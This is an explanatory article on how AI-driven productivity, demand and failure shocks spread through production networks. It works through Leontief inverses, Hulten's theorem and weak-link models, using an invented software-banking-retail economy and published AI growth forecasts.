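# How AI capability shocks spread through production networks

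## Input-output networks and the kinds of shock AI can cause

A production network is the web of purchases through which firms and sectors supply one another with inputs. Banks buy software, carmakers buy steel and computer chips, and shops buy banking services. A change in one sector can therefore affect costs, workloads and failures in sectors that had no part in it. Economists have studied such spillovers since the 1940s, mostly with coal mines, car factories and earthquakes in mind, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now causing them too.

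American carmakers told investors in October 2026 that memory chips and other materials had become more expensive. General Motors forecast a cost of up to $2 billion that year for materials including chips and diesel, and Ford expected commodities, memory and logistics to cost it about $2 billion more than the year before, according to NPR's *Tariffs, diesel and computer chips are driving up costs for automakers* (2026). Costs rose partly because chipmakers had shifted capacity to the advanced memory that AI data centres need, which left less ordinary memory for other buyers. This raised costs for carmakers whether or not they used AI themselves. Neither company separated memory from the other items, so these figures do not show how much of the cost AI caused.

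How people judge the risks of AI depends partly on how far such effects travel, how large they are when they arrive, and whether anyone could have foreseen them. A direct-use assessment examines an AI system, its intended uses and its users, but not the firms that depend on those users, so it leaves out the carmaker.

### Sectors, inputs and the input-output table

Economists group firms into sectors and divide each sector's spending into labour and intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services that a firm buys from other firms and uses up in production. Upstream means toward suppliers, and downstream means toward customers and, at the end of the chain, households. A sector can be both upstream and downstream of another. For example, software firms need bank accounts, and banks use software.

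An input-output table lists how much each sector buys from every other. A shock can travel from buyers back to the place of production, as when higher car sales in New York raise the demand for groceries in Detroit, or from a supplier forward to its customers, as when the closing of coal mines in Pennsylvania stops textile mills in New England. The method goes back to Wassily Leontief, whose 1941 study of the American economy gave both examples. *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2018), a survey of the modern field, quotes them.

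A small invented economy illustrates the arithmetic. Households earn $1,000 a year, all in wages, and spend 5% on software, 15% on banking and 80% in shops. Software firms use only labour. Banks spend 20% of their costs on software and the rest on labour. Retailers spend 10% on software, 10% on banking and the rest on labour. Competition holds every price down to cost, so costs equal sales.

Retailers sell only to households, so their sales are $800. They pay $80 of that to banks. Households pay banks another $150, so banks' sales are $230. Software firms receive $50 from households, $80 from retailers and $46 from banks (20% of the banks' $230), for total sales of $176.

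| Seller | To software | To banking | To retail | To households | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $0 | $46 | $80 | $50 | $176 |
| Banking | $0 | $0 | $80 | $150 | $230 |
| Retail | $0 | $0 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| Labour | $176 | $184 | $640 | | $1,000 |

Each row lists a seller's customers, and each column lists a buyer's costs. A sector's sales share, or Domar weight, is its total sales divided by GDP, which here is the $1,000 that households spend. The sales shares are 0.176 for software, 0.23 for banking and 0.80 for retail. They sum to 1.206 rather than 1 because they include sales between firms, while GDP counts only final purchases. Households spend 5 cents of each dollar directly on software, but software firms' total sales equal 17.6 cents per dollar of household spending.

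An economy with hundreds of sectors has too many payments to trace by hand, so we use a formula. It starts with a matrix A of input shares, with a row for each buyer and a column for each supplier.

| Buyer | Software | Banking | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banking | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Retail | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Multiplying A by itself gives the purchases that happen at one remove. Retailers buy banking, and banks buy software, so the entry for retail and software in A² is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. In this economy A³ contains only zeros, since software firms buy from nobody and every chain ends with them. Add the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and stands for each sector's own output, and the rounds sum to the Leontief inverse:

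(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Its entry for retail and software is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A dollar of retail sales therefore requires 12 cents of software. Shops buy 10 cents of this directly and the other 2 cents indirectly, through the banking services they use. Weighting the software column by household spending reproduces the sales share: 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.176.

Real networks have loops, so the sum has no last term. If software firms spent 10% of their costs on banking and banks spent 20% of theirs on software, a dollar of software sales would send 10 cents to banks, and 2 of those cents would come back as orders for software, then 0.04 of a cent, and so on. The rounds shrink because every sector spends part of its money on labour. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Production Networks* (2022), use the same inverse to find "systemically important" firms, meaning that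 a shock to them can have big consequences for the economy at large.

### Why supply shocks run downstream and demand shocks upstream

A supply shock changes what a sector can make from its inputs, while a demand shock changes how much buyers want of its product. In the standard model, the two travel through the network in opposite directions because of the Cobb-Douglas assumption that buyers divide their spending in fixed proportions regardless of prices. If software takes 20% of banks' budgets and becomes 10% cheaper, banks buy about 10% more of it and still spend 20% of their budgets on it. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change, is then exactly 1.

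Suppose AI lets software firms produce 10% more from each hour of work. (Percentage changes here are logarithmic, which are close to ordinary ones when small.) The price of software falls by 10%. Software makes up 20% of a bank's costs, so banking becomes 2% cheaper. Retailers save 1% through the software they buy and 0.2% through their banks, so shop prices fall by 1.2% even if no shop uses AI. These three price falls equal the 10% gain times the entries in the software column of the Leontief inverse, which are 1, 0.20 and 0.12. The household's whole basket becomes 1.76% cheaper, which is 10% times software's sales share. This is an instance of a much more general result, Hulten's theorem.

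If the 10% gain is in banking, it can affect both a supplier, software, and a customer, retail. Banks charge 10% less, sell 10% more and take in the same $230. They still spend 20% of it on software, whose price has not changed, so software firms sell the same amount and receive the same $46. Retailers get cheaper banking and cut their prices by 1%. The price and quantity effects cancel exactly for software firms but not for retailers.

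Demand shocks spread to suppliers through orders. If the government taxes households $10 and spends the money on banking services, software firms gain $2 of orders, because banks need 20 cents of software for each dollar of new business. Software firms also lose $1.76 because households have less to spend, so their net gain is 24 cents. Shops lose $8 of sales, entirely because of the tax. Their banking costs don't rise, since a bank that can expand at constant cost has no reason to raise its price. A VoxEU column uses tyres and cars to show how productivity and demand shocks spread differently: a change in tyre makers' productivity mainly affects car makers, while a change in government spending on cars affects tyre makers. The column reports that US manufacturing data from 1991 to 2009 broadly fit this pattern.

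Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi trace the absence of upstream effects from supply shocks to three assumptions: Cobb-Douglas buyers, a single basic factor of production such as labour, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. Without the assumption about buyers, a supply shock can also affect rival suppliers. Suppose retailers can substitute software for banking with an elasticity of 2 rather than 1. When software gets 10% cheaper, they spend more on it and cut their payments to banks from $80 to about $77. The banks' output then grows by 0.6%, compared with 2% in the standard case. Where few firms share a market, a productivity gain may also go partly into a higher markup, so less of it reaches the customer.

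The Leontief inverse also gives only the final effect of a shock, after all firms have adjusted. Real firms change prices and orders a step at a time, and another shock usually arrives before they finish. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Mandel and Veetil, 2026) models a network in which each change in a firm's productivity sends out a wave, and new waves start before the old ones have died away. On a reconstruction of the US network of buyers and sellers, the resulting swings in the growth of total output were about a tenth as large as in an economy that settles fully after every shock, because the waves partly cancel. This result applies to a constant stream of random productivity changes at individual firms. After a single lasting change in productivity, the same model converges on the static answer, so a lasting fall in the cost of software would still reach shop prices,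 but with a delay.

### Three kinds of AI shock

A capability shock is a change in what AI can do, or in its price, that is quick and large enough to alter a sector's costs, output or workload. It can enter a production network in three ways, which differ in whom they affect and in how much of the effect an assessor would find by examining the AI system and its users.

**Cheaper or better output.** A sector adopts AI and sells its product for less, or sells a better one. India's IT services companies, which take in about $315 billion a year writing and running software for other businesses, are an example. Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*, report that clients of one of them, Persistent Systems, want the same work for 25% to 30% less, according to its head. In the invented economy, this is the supply shock to software, and the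 saving passes downstream to software's customers.

How much of the savings from AI reaches customers depends on bargaining. Cognizant, another IT company, agreed to split them with Daimler Truck, so the truck maker gets only a part. Suppliers' revenue may fall when they cut prices, although with Cobb-Douglas customers, lower prices would bring in enough extra work to leave it unchanged. webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce the industry's revenue by 3% to 4% in the 2027 fiscal year. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, one of the largest of these companies, says that new work has so far made up for such losses there. Some customers have begun to use AI to do the work themselves, which removes the purchase from the network.

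A direct-use assessment of a coding model would cover the programmers who use it and the faults in their code. It would probably leave out effects beyond the IT company, such as the lower costs at Daimler Truck and any harm to the truck maker's customers from faults in the cheaper code.

AI can cause a surge in demand for its own inputs. As AI systems become more useful, their owners order more chips, electricity and buildings. Under the direction rule, this surge should spread upstream to suppliers and leave other buyers unaffected. In the case of memory chips, however, other buyers have been affected, because makers turned to high-bandwidth memory, the advanced type that AI uses, and ordinary memory became scarce. ChinaTechNews' *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) reports that the price of 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory in one Hong Kong shop rose from HK$300–400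 to HK$1,500, and that the shop's manager said business had halved since prices began to rise. Samsung's chief financial officer expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028.

The missing assumption is constant returns. Suppose that memory plants can make 100 units at $1 each, and that data centres spend $40 on them while car and computer makers spend $60. The data centres then triple their spending to $120, which raises total spending to $180. If the plants could expand at constant cost, they would make 180 units, the price would stay at $1, and the car and computer makers would be unaffected. If the plants can make only 100 units, the price rises to $1.80, and the car and computer makers' $60 buys about 33 units instead of 60. The demand shock becomes a supply shock for every other buyer of memory, and it then spreads downstream in the usual way. CBS News'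 *Gadget prices have fallen for decades. Then AI happened* links higher prices for personal electronics to this shortage, and McGreevy (2026), in *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply*, relays a policy report's warning that phones, computers and cars could all cost more.

A direct-use assessment would find almost no effect here, even if it covered every model on the market. A carmaker that pays more for memory may not use or buy any AI system, and the shortage came from the combined memory orders for all AI systems, not from any single one.

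**AI can suddenly create work, or cause a failure, that other sectors must absorb.** Since April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding software flaws faster than companies and governments can repair them. The number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to help some 3,000 of its own technical staff install repairs (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*).

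This kind of shock spreads through a supply link without changing the supplier's price. The bank may pay no more for its software than before, but it needs more labour to keep that software safe. An analyst who looked only at software prices would miss the shock, which should be entered in the sector that does the work. If repairs meant that banks needed 5% more of every input to provide the same service, banking would cost 5% more, shop prices would rise by 0.5%, and the household's basket would cost 1.15% more. Flaws in widely used software usually burden several sectors at once. If retailers also needed 5% more of every input, the basket would cost 5.15% more.

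Failures fit the model less well. Hendrix and Faler cite a run of outages in November 2026, at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration among others, as a sign that hurried repairs were breaking systems. In the invented economy, a bank that lost nine-tenths of its software but kept all its staff would still provide 63% of its usual services, because Cobb-Douglas production lets labour make up for much of the loss. That figure seems implausibly high. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on earlier research on production networks to argue that when one supplier controls an input that is hard to replace, a failure there can spread to everything downstream.

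An assessor who considered only the direct uses of an AI model that finds software flaws would examine the attackers who might use it and the security teams it was built for. The assessor would miss the repair crews at firms that run the affected software and the customers of a bank whose payments stop after a bad update. Tracing purchases further is hard because firms generally know their own suppliers, but the suppliers behind those are often hidden. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence* notes, measured exposure to foreign shocks understates true exposure.

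## The view that a sector's sales share measures the whole effect

If economists had to trace every chain of purchases to work out the total effect of a shock, they would rarely succeed. On a long-standing view they don't have to, because the sector's sales share already includes every chain. This view rests on Hulten's theorem, named after the American economist Charles Hulten. In an efficient economy, a small productivity change in a sector moves output by that change times the sector's sales share. In symbols:

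d log(GDP) / d log(zᵢ) = λᵢ = pᵢyᵢ / GDP

Here zᵢ is the productivity of sector i, pᵢ is the price of its output, yᵢ is the quantity it produces, and λᵢ is its sales share. An economy is efficient if its workers and inputs are already in the uses where they are worth most. In the standard model, perfect competition without monopolies or distorting taxes makes an economy efficient.

### Why the theorem holds

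Suppose software firms in the invented economy learn to produce 1% more from the same inputs, and nobody else changes anything. Software sales are $176, so the extra software is worth $1.76 at market prices. GDP is $1,000, so it rises by 0.176%. Market prices are the right measure because, under competition, customers buy software until the last dollar's worth adds a dollar to what they can produce or enjoy.

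Firms will then move workers and change their purchases to use the cheaper software, which adds slightly to the gain. Before the change, an hour of labour produced as much value in a shop as in a bank, since otherwise employers would have moved it. Moving $10 of labour from shops to banks would have reduced retail output by $10 and raised banking output by $10. After the software improves, labour is worth perhaps 1% more in banks than in shops, so the same move adds about 10 cents. Because the improvement is small, firms also move little labour. The extra gain is therefore one small number multiplied by another, which economists call a second-order effect. If the shock is half as large, the direct gain halves but the gain from moving workers falls to a quarter, so for small enough shocks almost all of the gain is direct.

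Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi prove this by imagining a planner who allocates all labour and goods to make households as well off as possible. Each good has a shadow value, the amount by which households' wellbeing would rise with one more unit of it. By the envelope theorem, the planner can ignore any reallocation when calculating the effect of a small improvement. A 1% gain in a sector is therefore worth 1% of the sector's output, valued at the shadow value. In an efficient market economy, shadow values are proportional to prices, so the value of this gain, divided by the value of everything households buy, is 1% of the sector's sales share.

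Hulten's theorem does not depend on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, because its proof works for any production function with constant returns to scale. The proof also does not use the sector's position in the network, so two sectors with equal sales have equal effects on total output, even if one sells only to households and the other only to firms.

### The sales share already includes the indirect effects

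Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, asked how much of economic growth comes from productivity. Economists usually measured productivity growth as the growth in output left after subtracting the growth in inputs. Hulten objected that some inputs are themselves products, so a productivity gain in one sector increases the inputs available to others. He therefore separated the productivity change that starts in a sector from the effect on that sector of productivity changes across all sectors. He compared this to taxation, where the business that pays a tax may pass the burden on to somebody else.

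He then proved that adding up the changes where they start, weighted by sales shares, gives the same total as adding up the changes in what households finally receive, weighted by shares of household spending. The table applies both methods to a 10% gain in software.

| Sector | Gain that starts there | Sales share | Contribution | Rise in what households get | Share of household spending | Contribution |
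|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 0.176 | 1.76% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.50% |
| Banking | 0 | 0.230 | 0 | 2% | 0.15 | 0.30% |
| Retail | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.96% |
| Total | | | 1.76% | | | 1.76% |

Households get only 0.50 percentage points of the 1.76% gain through the software they buy themselves. The other 1.26 points, about 72% of the gain, reach them through banks and shops, so an estimate based only on household spending on software would miss most of it. The 1.76% already includes the savings at banks and shops, and adding them again would count them twice and give 3.02%.

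In *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, Syrquin (1987) called the magnification of productivity gains that some economists had attributed to trade between sectors "more illusory than real", because the same total growth can be written either as an average of effects on sectors or as a sum of changes within them. The sales shares in the invented economy sum to 1.206, so a 10% gain in all three sectors at once would raise total output by 12.06%, which includes the output that sectors gain from one another's improvements.

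The production network still affects how large the sales shares are. Bahal and Lenzo (2022), in *How Production Networks Amplify Shocks*, estimate how fast each of 43 countries would have grown from 2000 to 2014 with another country's pattern of purchases between sectors but the same household spending shares. With China's pattern, the United States would have grown 18.5% faster, or about 2.4% a year instead of 2%. A country whose sectors buy more from one another has larger sales shares, and so grows more from the same improvements. Sales shares don't show which links between sectors spread the gain, though, so Bahal and Lenzo needed data on purchases between sectors to separate the part that spreads through other sectors.

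### Why shocks to hubs do not average out

If sales shares measure the effect of each shock, they also determine how much an economy fluctuates when many sectors have good and bad years at random. Macroeconomists long thought that such shocks had little effect on the economy as a whole. Robert Lucas argued in 1977 that with many sectors, one sector's bad year would roughly cancel another's good one.

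Suppose that the shocks are independent and that each sector's productivity typically varies by σ. Variances of independent shocks add up, so the typical swing in total output is:

σ × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

When all n sectors have the same sales share, the aggregate volatility caused by independent sector shocks shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of sectors halves it. When one sector supplies all the others, its sales share stays large however many sectors there are, so shocks to it do not average out.

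The next table shows both cases for an economy where labour makes up half of every sector's costs and σ is 10%. In the balanced economy, all sectors are equally important as suppliers. In the other, a single hub produces all the intermediate inputs, including its own.

| Number of sectors | Typical swing, balanced economy | Typical swing, one hub |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

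Real economies lie between the two. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012), Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues mapped the purchases between 474 American industries in 1997 and found that a small number of them supplied a very large part of the economy, directly or through their customers. They measured this with a sector's second-order degree, which is high if the sector supplies other important suppliers. They calculated from its distribution that swings in total output shrink more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows. Going from 100 sectors to 10,000 would at most halve the swings, whereas Lucas's argument implies that they would fall to a tenth. The calculation assumes that the pattern among 474 industries also holds for finer divisions of the economy.

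Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that volatility depends on how unequal sectors are as suppliers. An economy is not more volatile just because each sector buys from only a few others, and shocks average out at the usual rate as long as no sector becomes disproportionately important as a supplier. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, had reached a similar result for firms. When a few firms are vastly larger than the rest, the shocks to each firm do not cancel out. He found that shocks specific to the 100 largest US firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

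Neither result contradicts Hulten's theorem. A hub has a large sales share because many firms buy from it, so ranking sectors by sales share will identify it. In the one-hub economy above, the hub's sales are about as large as GDP. A defender of the sales-share view can therefore accept that a shock to one supplier may strongly affect the whole economy, and still hold that the supplier's sales share measures how much.

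However, the sales share doesn't show which sectors are affected. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi compare economies that have identical sales shares but differ in how evenly their sectors buy from one another. Total output is equally volatile in all of them. When sectors spread their purchases more evenly, each sector's output is steadier, but sectors rise and fall together more. This matters to a bank or regulator that wants to know which sectors will have trouble at the same time, but not to someone who cares only about total output.

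The hub result also doesn't cover all the worries that prompted it. Acemoglu and colleagues open with the head of Ford asking the US Senate in November 2008 to help his rivals General Motors and Chrysler. He argued that if either collapsed, the suppliers they shared with Ford would be in trouble, and Ford's own production could stop within days. That shock would travel upstream from a failed carmaker to its suppliers, then downstream to Ford. In the model behind the hub result, which uses Cobb-Douglas production, productivity shocks travel only downstream, and no firm goes bankrupt.

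### Acemoglu's calculation for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to AI in a paper that he first issued in 2024. He divides production into tasks, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer, and asks how much cheaper AI makes them. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, then rises by:

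share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu took the numbers from earlier studies. AI could in principle help with about 20% of work tasks, weighted by their value. Companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with professional writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66%, which *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* presents as an upper estimate of the rise in TFP over ten years.

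This formula uses shares of GDP and Hulten's uses sales shares, but both include indirect effects. In the invented economy, software firms pay $176 in wages, so making all their work 10% cheaper raises output by 1.76%, the same as before. For banks the two formulas can differ, because banks also buy software. If AI saved 10% of banks' labour, which costs $184, output would rise by 1.84%. If it let them use 10% less of every input, including software, the weight would be based on their $230 of sales, and output would rise by 2.3%. The right weight therefore depends on which kind of saving analysts mean.

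The 0.66% is a forecast from 2024, based on those early experiments, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. The formula gives a gain of 2.9% if companies use AI for all of the exposed tasks with the same savings, and 5.7% if the savings also double. Economists have since made other estimates with many sectors and newer data.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, makes a different objection, that Acemoglu's paper announces a wide scope but excludes the most important channels. For example, AI might speed up research in many fields, which the essay suggests could double the rate of productivity growth. This objection doesn't challenge Hulten's theorem, which converts a given change in productivity into a change in output. Anyone using the theorem has to estimate separately how much AI will change productivity. If AI does speed up research, an estimate that counts only the gains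 from cheaper tasks will be too low, even if every number in it is correct.

### The conditions, and which of them AI strains

Hulten's theorem describes the effect within a single period. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) makes this explicit by holding each sector's capital fixed for the period. Over longer periods, firms also invest part of the gain, which raises later output. Even within one period, the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and some kinds of AI shock fit those conditions poorly.

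The formula is generally accurate only for small shocks. With Cobb-Douglas buyers it is exact for a shock of any size, because sales shares never change. Otherwise the shares change as the shock grows, so a share measured beforehand predicts the effect less accurately, especially when an input is hard to replace. AI may well bring large shocks, such as the 25% to 30% price cuts that clients of Persistent Systems want.

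The formula is harder to apply to free software. Many firms depend on software components that volunteers give away. Such a component has no sales, so its sales share is zero, and by the formula even a 10% change in it would have no effect on output. This may be a good approximation for a slight improvement, but it is a bad one for a flaw that forces thousands of firms to stop and make repairs. An analyst could still apply the theorem to the repairs, using the sales shares of the sectors that do the work.

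**Prices have to equal costs.** Suppose that banks in the invented economy charge 25% more than their costs and pay the profit to households. Households and shops still spend $230 on banking, but banks' costs are now only $184, and they spend 20% of that, $36.80, on software. Software's sales therefore fall from $176 to about $167. A 10% gain in software still makes banking 2% cheaper and raises output by 1.76%, but the sales share would give only 1.67%. If retailers also charged 25% more than their costs, software's sales share would fall to 0.148, and the true effect would be almost a fifth larger than the sales share gives. Bahal and Lenzo note that with distortions like these, the correct weights come from sectors' costs instead of their sales.

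The argument that rearranging inputs adds nothing also fails when firms charge markups. If banks charge 25% above cost, the last $10 of labour in a bank produces $12.50 of value, while in a competitive shop it produces $10. A shock that moves workers from shops to banks therefore brings an additional gain, and one that moves them the other way brings a loss. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi describe research that splits the effect of a shock into the improvement in technology and the change in how well the economy uses its resources. In an efficient economy, the second part is zero to first order.

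This condition is less likely to hold for AI because a few companies supply most of the advanced chips and the leading models, and they may be able to charge far more than their costs. The shock can also change markups, as when Cognizant keeps part of the savings from AI in its agreement with Daimler Truck.

**Scarce inputs have to reach their best uses.** The theorem requires that prices direct a scarce input to the buyers who value it most, and that the other inputs do not sit idle in the meantime. For small shocks, it doesn't require workers to change jobs, since moving them would add almost nothing.

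Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, consider a 5% fall in productivity in a market for integrated circuits worth $500 billion a year. After everybody has adjusted, circuits cost about 5% more, and the loss is about $25 billion, as in Hulten's theorem. In the short run, however, contracts may keep prices from rising, and buyers may be unable to find other suppliers. In that case, a 5% shortage of circuits stops 5% of the production of everything that contains them. Those final goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion, ten times as large.

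The larger figure is close to a worst case, in which the shortage hits all producers of an input and nobody can do without it. If prices adjust enough that the remaining circuits go to the most valuable products, the loss lies between the two figures. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) examines a related case, in which firms cannot freely change their inputs, and derives the condition under which Hulten's theorem still holds. When the condition fails, the effect of a shock to some sectors can differ from their sales shares.

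AI strains this condition mostly when systems fail or work arrives suddenly. A bank whose software stops after a bad update has hours to find a substitute, and its staff may have little to do while they wait. By contrast, a lasting fall in the cost of software gives firms time to renegotiate contracts and change suppliers, so the sales share is probably a good first estimate of its effect.

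## The view that weak links shrink gains and enlarge losses

A large shock also changes the sales share itself, by an amount that depends on how easily buyers can replace the product. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the retailer Walmart with American electricity production, each of which had sales of about 4% of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, equal shocks to the two would do equal damage to total output. Baqaee and Farhi's results, which account for this change in sales share, support what most people would expect, that a large failure of the electricity supply would do far more damage than a large failure at Walmart.

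### How the sales share moves

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats output as a straight line near the starting point. Baqaee and Farhi add the next term, which captures the curve. If x is the change in the logarithm of sector i's productivity, then:

change in log(GDP) ≈ λᵢx + ½ (dλᵢ / d log zᵢ) x²

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. The second depends on how fast the sector's sales share changes as its productivity rises. With Cobb-Douglas buyers, the second term is zero. When the inputs are complements (an elasticity of substitution below 1), the share usually falls after a gain and rises after a loss. Because x² is positive for both gains and losses, the second term then makes gains smaller and losses larger. When the inputs are substitutes, it does the opposite.

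The invented economy of software firms, banks and shops shows how much this can matter. Software firms there use only labour, so software's sales share of 0.176 is also the share of national income that software workers earn. Everybody else earns the other 0.824. Suppose that the economy combines software with all other work at an elasticity of 0.5, and that nobody can change jobs. If S is the amount of software relative to the starting point, output relative to the starting point is:

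Y = 1 / (0.176/S + 0.824)

If S halves, output falls to 1/(0.352 + 0.824) = 0.85, a loss of 15%, compared with 11.5% under Cobb-Douglas. Buyers cannot easily replace software, so they bid up its price, which nearly triples, and its sales share rises from 17.6% to about 30%. If S doubles, output rises by 9.6%, compared with 13% under Cobb-Douglas. Buyers have little use for twice as much software with the same amount of everything else, so its price falls by 70% and its sales share drops below 10%.

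| Software productivity | Cobb-Douglas | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | −33% | −61% | −48% |
| Half | −11.5% | −15% | −13% |
| Double | +13% | +9.6% | +11% |
| Unlimited | No limit | +21% | +47% |

In the last column, workers can change jobs freely, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.176/√S + 0.824)², where S is now the productivity of software workers. After a loss, people move into software and make up part of the shortfall. After a gain, software needs fewer people, so some leave to produce other things. Baqaee and Farhi think fixed jobs better describe the short run, and free movement later years.

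Even unlimited software adds only 21% to output if workers stay in their current jobs, because everything else remains as scarce as before. Losses have no such limit. For small shocks, however, the second-order term is negligible. If workers stay in their jobs, it is 0.4% as large as Hulten's first-order term for a 1% shock, and 29% as large when productivity halves.

Lower elasticities also give more believable results for the bank that loses nine-tenths of its software. The bank provides 36% of its usual services with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12% with an elasticity of 0.1, instead of 63%.

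### Oil and seventy years of growth

Baqaee and Farhi test the theory on the oil shocks of the 1970s. OPEC restricted supply in 1973 and 1979, and the price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production fell 13% below trend. Spending on crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. To include the second-order term, they average the shares before and after the shock. The average is 4.7%, which raises the estimated loss to 0.61%.

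They say the 13% is open to dispute, but a shortfall of any size would have caused a loss about 2.6 times as large as the 1972 share implied. The calculation leaves out lost investment and employment, so the full loss was probably larger. It also uses the 1979 share, which nobody knew in 1972, so a forecaster would have needed the elasticity instead.

Baqaee and Farhi also simulated an economy of 88 American industries in which inputs are hard to replace. Retail trade and the oil and gas industry have about the same sales share, but a large fall in productivity hurt the economy much more when it hit oil and gas. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, and oil and gas producers buy relatively little from other industries, so sending them more supplies cannot raise their output much. When the simulated industries had good and bad years at random, the losses from bad years were larger than the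 gains from good ones. Over four-year periods, this made average output 1.3% lower than in a nearly Cobb-Douglas economy.

Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, find a larger loss. In their model of 174 American industries, equally likely good and bad shocks leave productivity 4.8% lower in the long run. Their earlier work found that bad shocks to several industries reinforce one another, while good ones partly offset one another. A plausible reason is that a productivity loss in banking makes banking a larger share of its customers' costs, so a later loss at the banks' suppliers affects those customers more. The 4.8% figure is rough, because about one in seven of the elasticities they estimated was zero or negative, and a firm that minimises its costs cannot have a negative elasticity.

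Complementarity also slows growth over long periods. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products become cheaper and its share of sales shrinks, so slowly improving industries gradually make up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that American productivity would have grown by 87% rather than 68% between 1948 and 2014 if every industry had kept its 1948 sales share. Some of that difference comes from households changing what they buy as they get richer, rather than from complementarity.

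The results so far apply to whole industries. Rival firms in one industry usually sell substitutes, so for individual firms the asymmetry reverses. If a bank fails, its customers move to other banks, which limits the loss, while a bank that improves attracts customers, which enlarges the gain. A flaw in one bank's own system is therefore a much milder shock than a flaw in software that all banks run.

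### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for AI

A weak link is an input or task that is hard to replace and so limits output however good the others become. Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the idea to growth, which he said depends on what is essential and yet hard to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers as an example. A person with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

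Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this into a forecast in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, output requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. If machines did every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. As evidence for a low elasticity, they cite the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently even though computing power grew enormously, which is consistent with computers being a complement to other inputs and becoming cheaper.

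They first ask what would happen if AI could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s = 0.176 and σ = 0.5, this gives the 21% in the table above. The real software industry is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.3. These figures probably understate the gain, because the 2% covers software publishers but leaves out programmers at banks, shops and other businesses.

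Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 18%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the elasticity. Output would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the amount of work done there, output would rise by about 48% even at an elasticity of 0.3.

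These exercises hold the set of automated tasks fixed, and Jones and Tonetti's study of the past suggests that this set matters most. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving just as fast.

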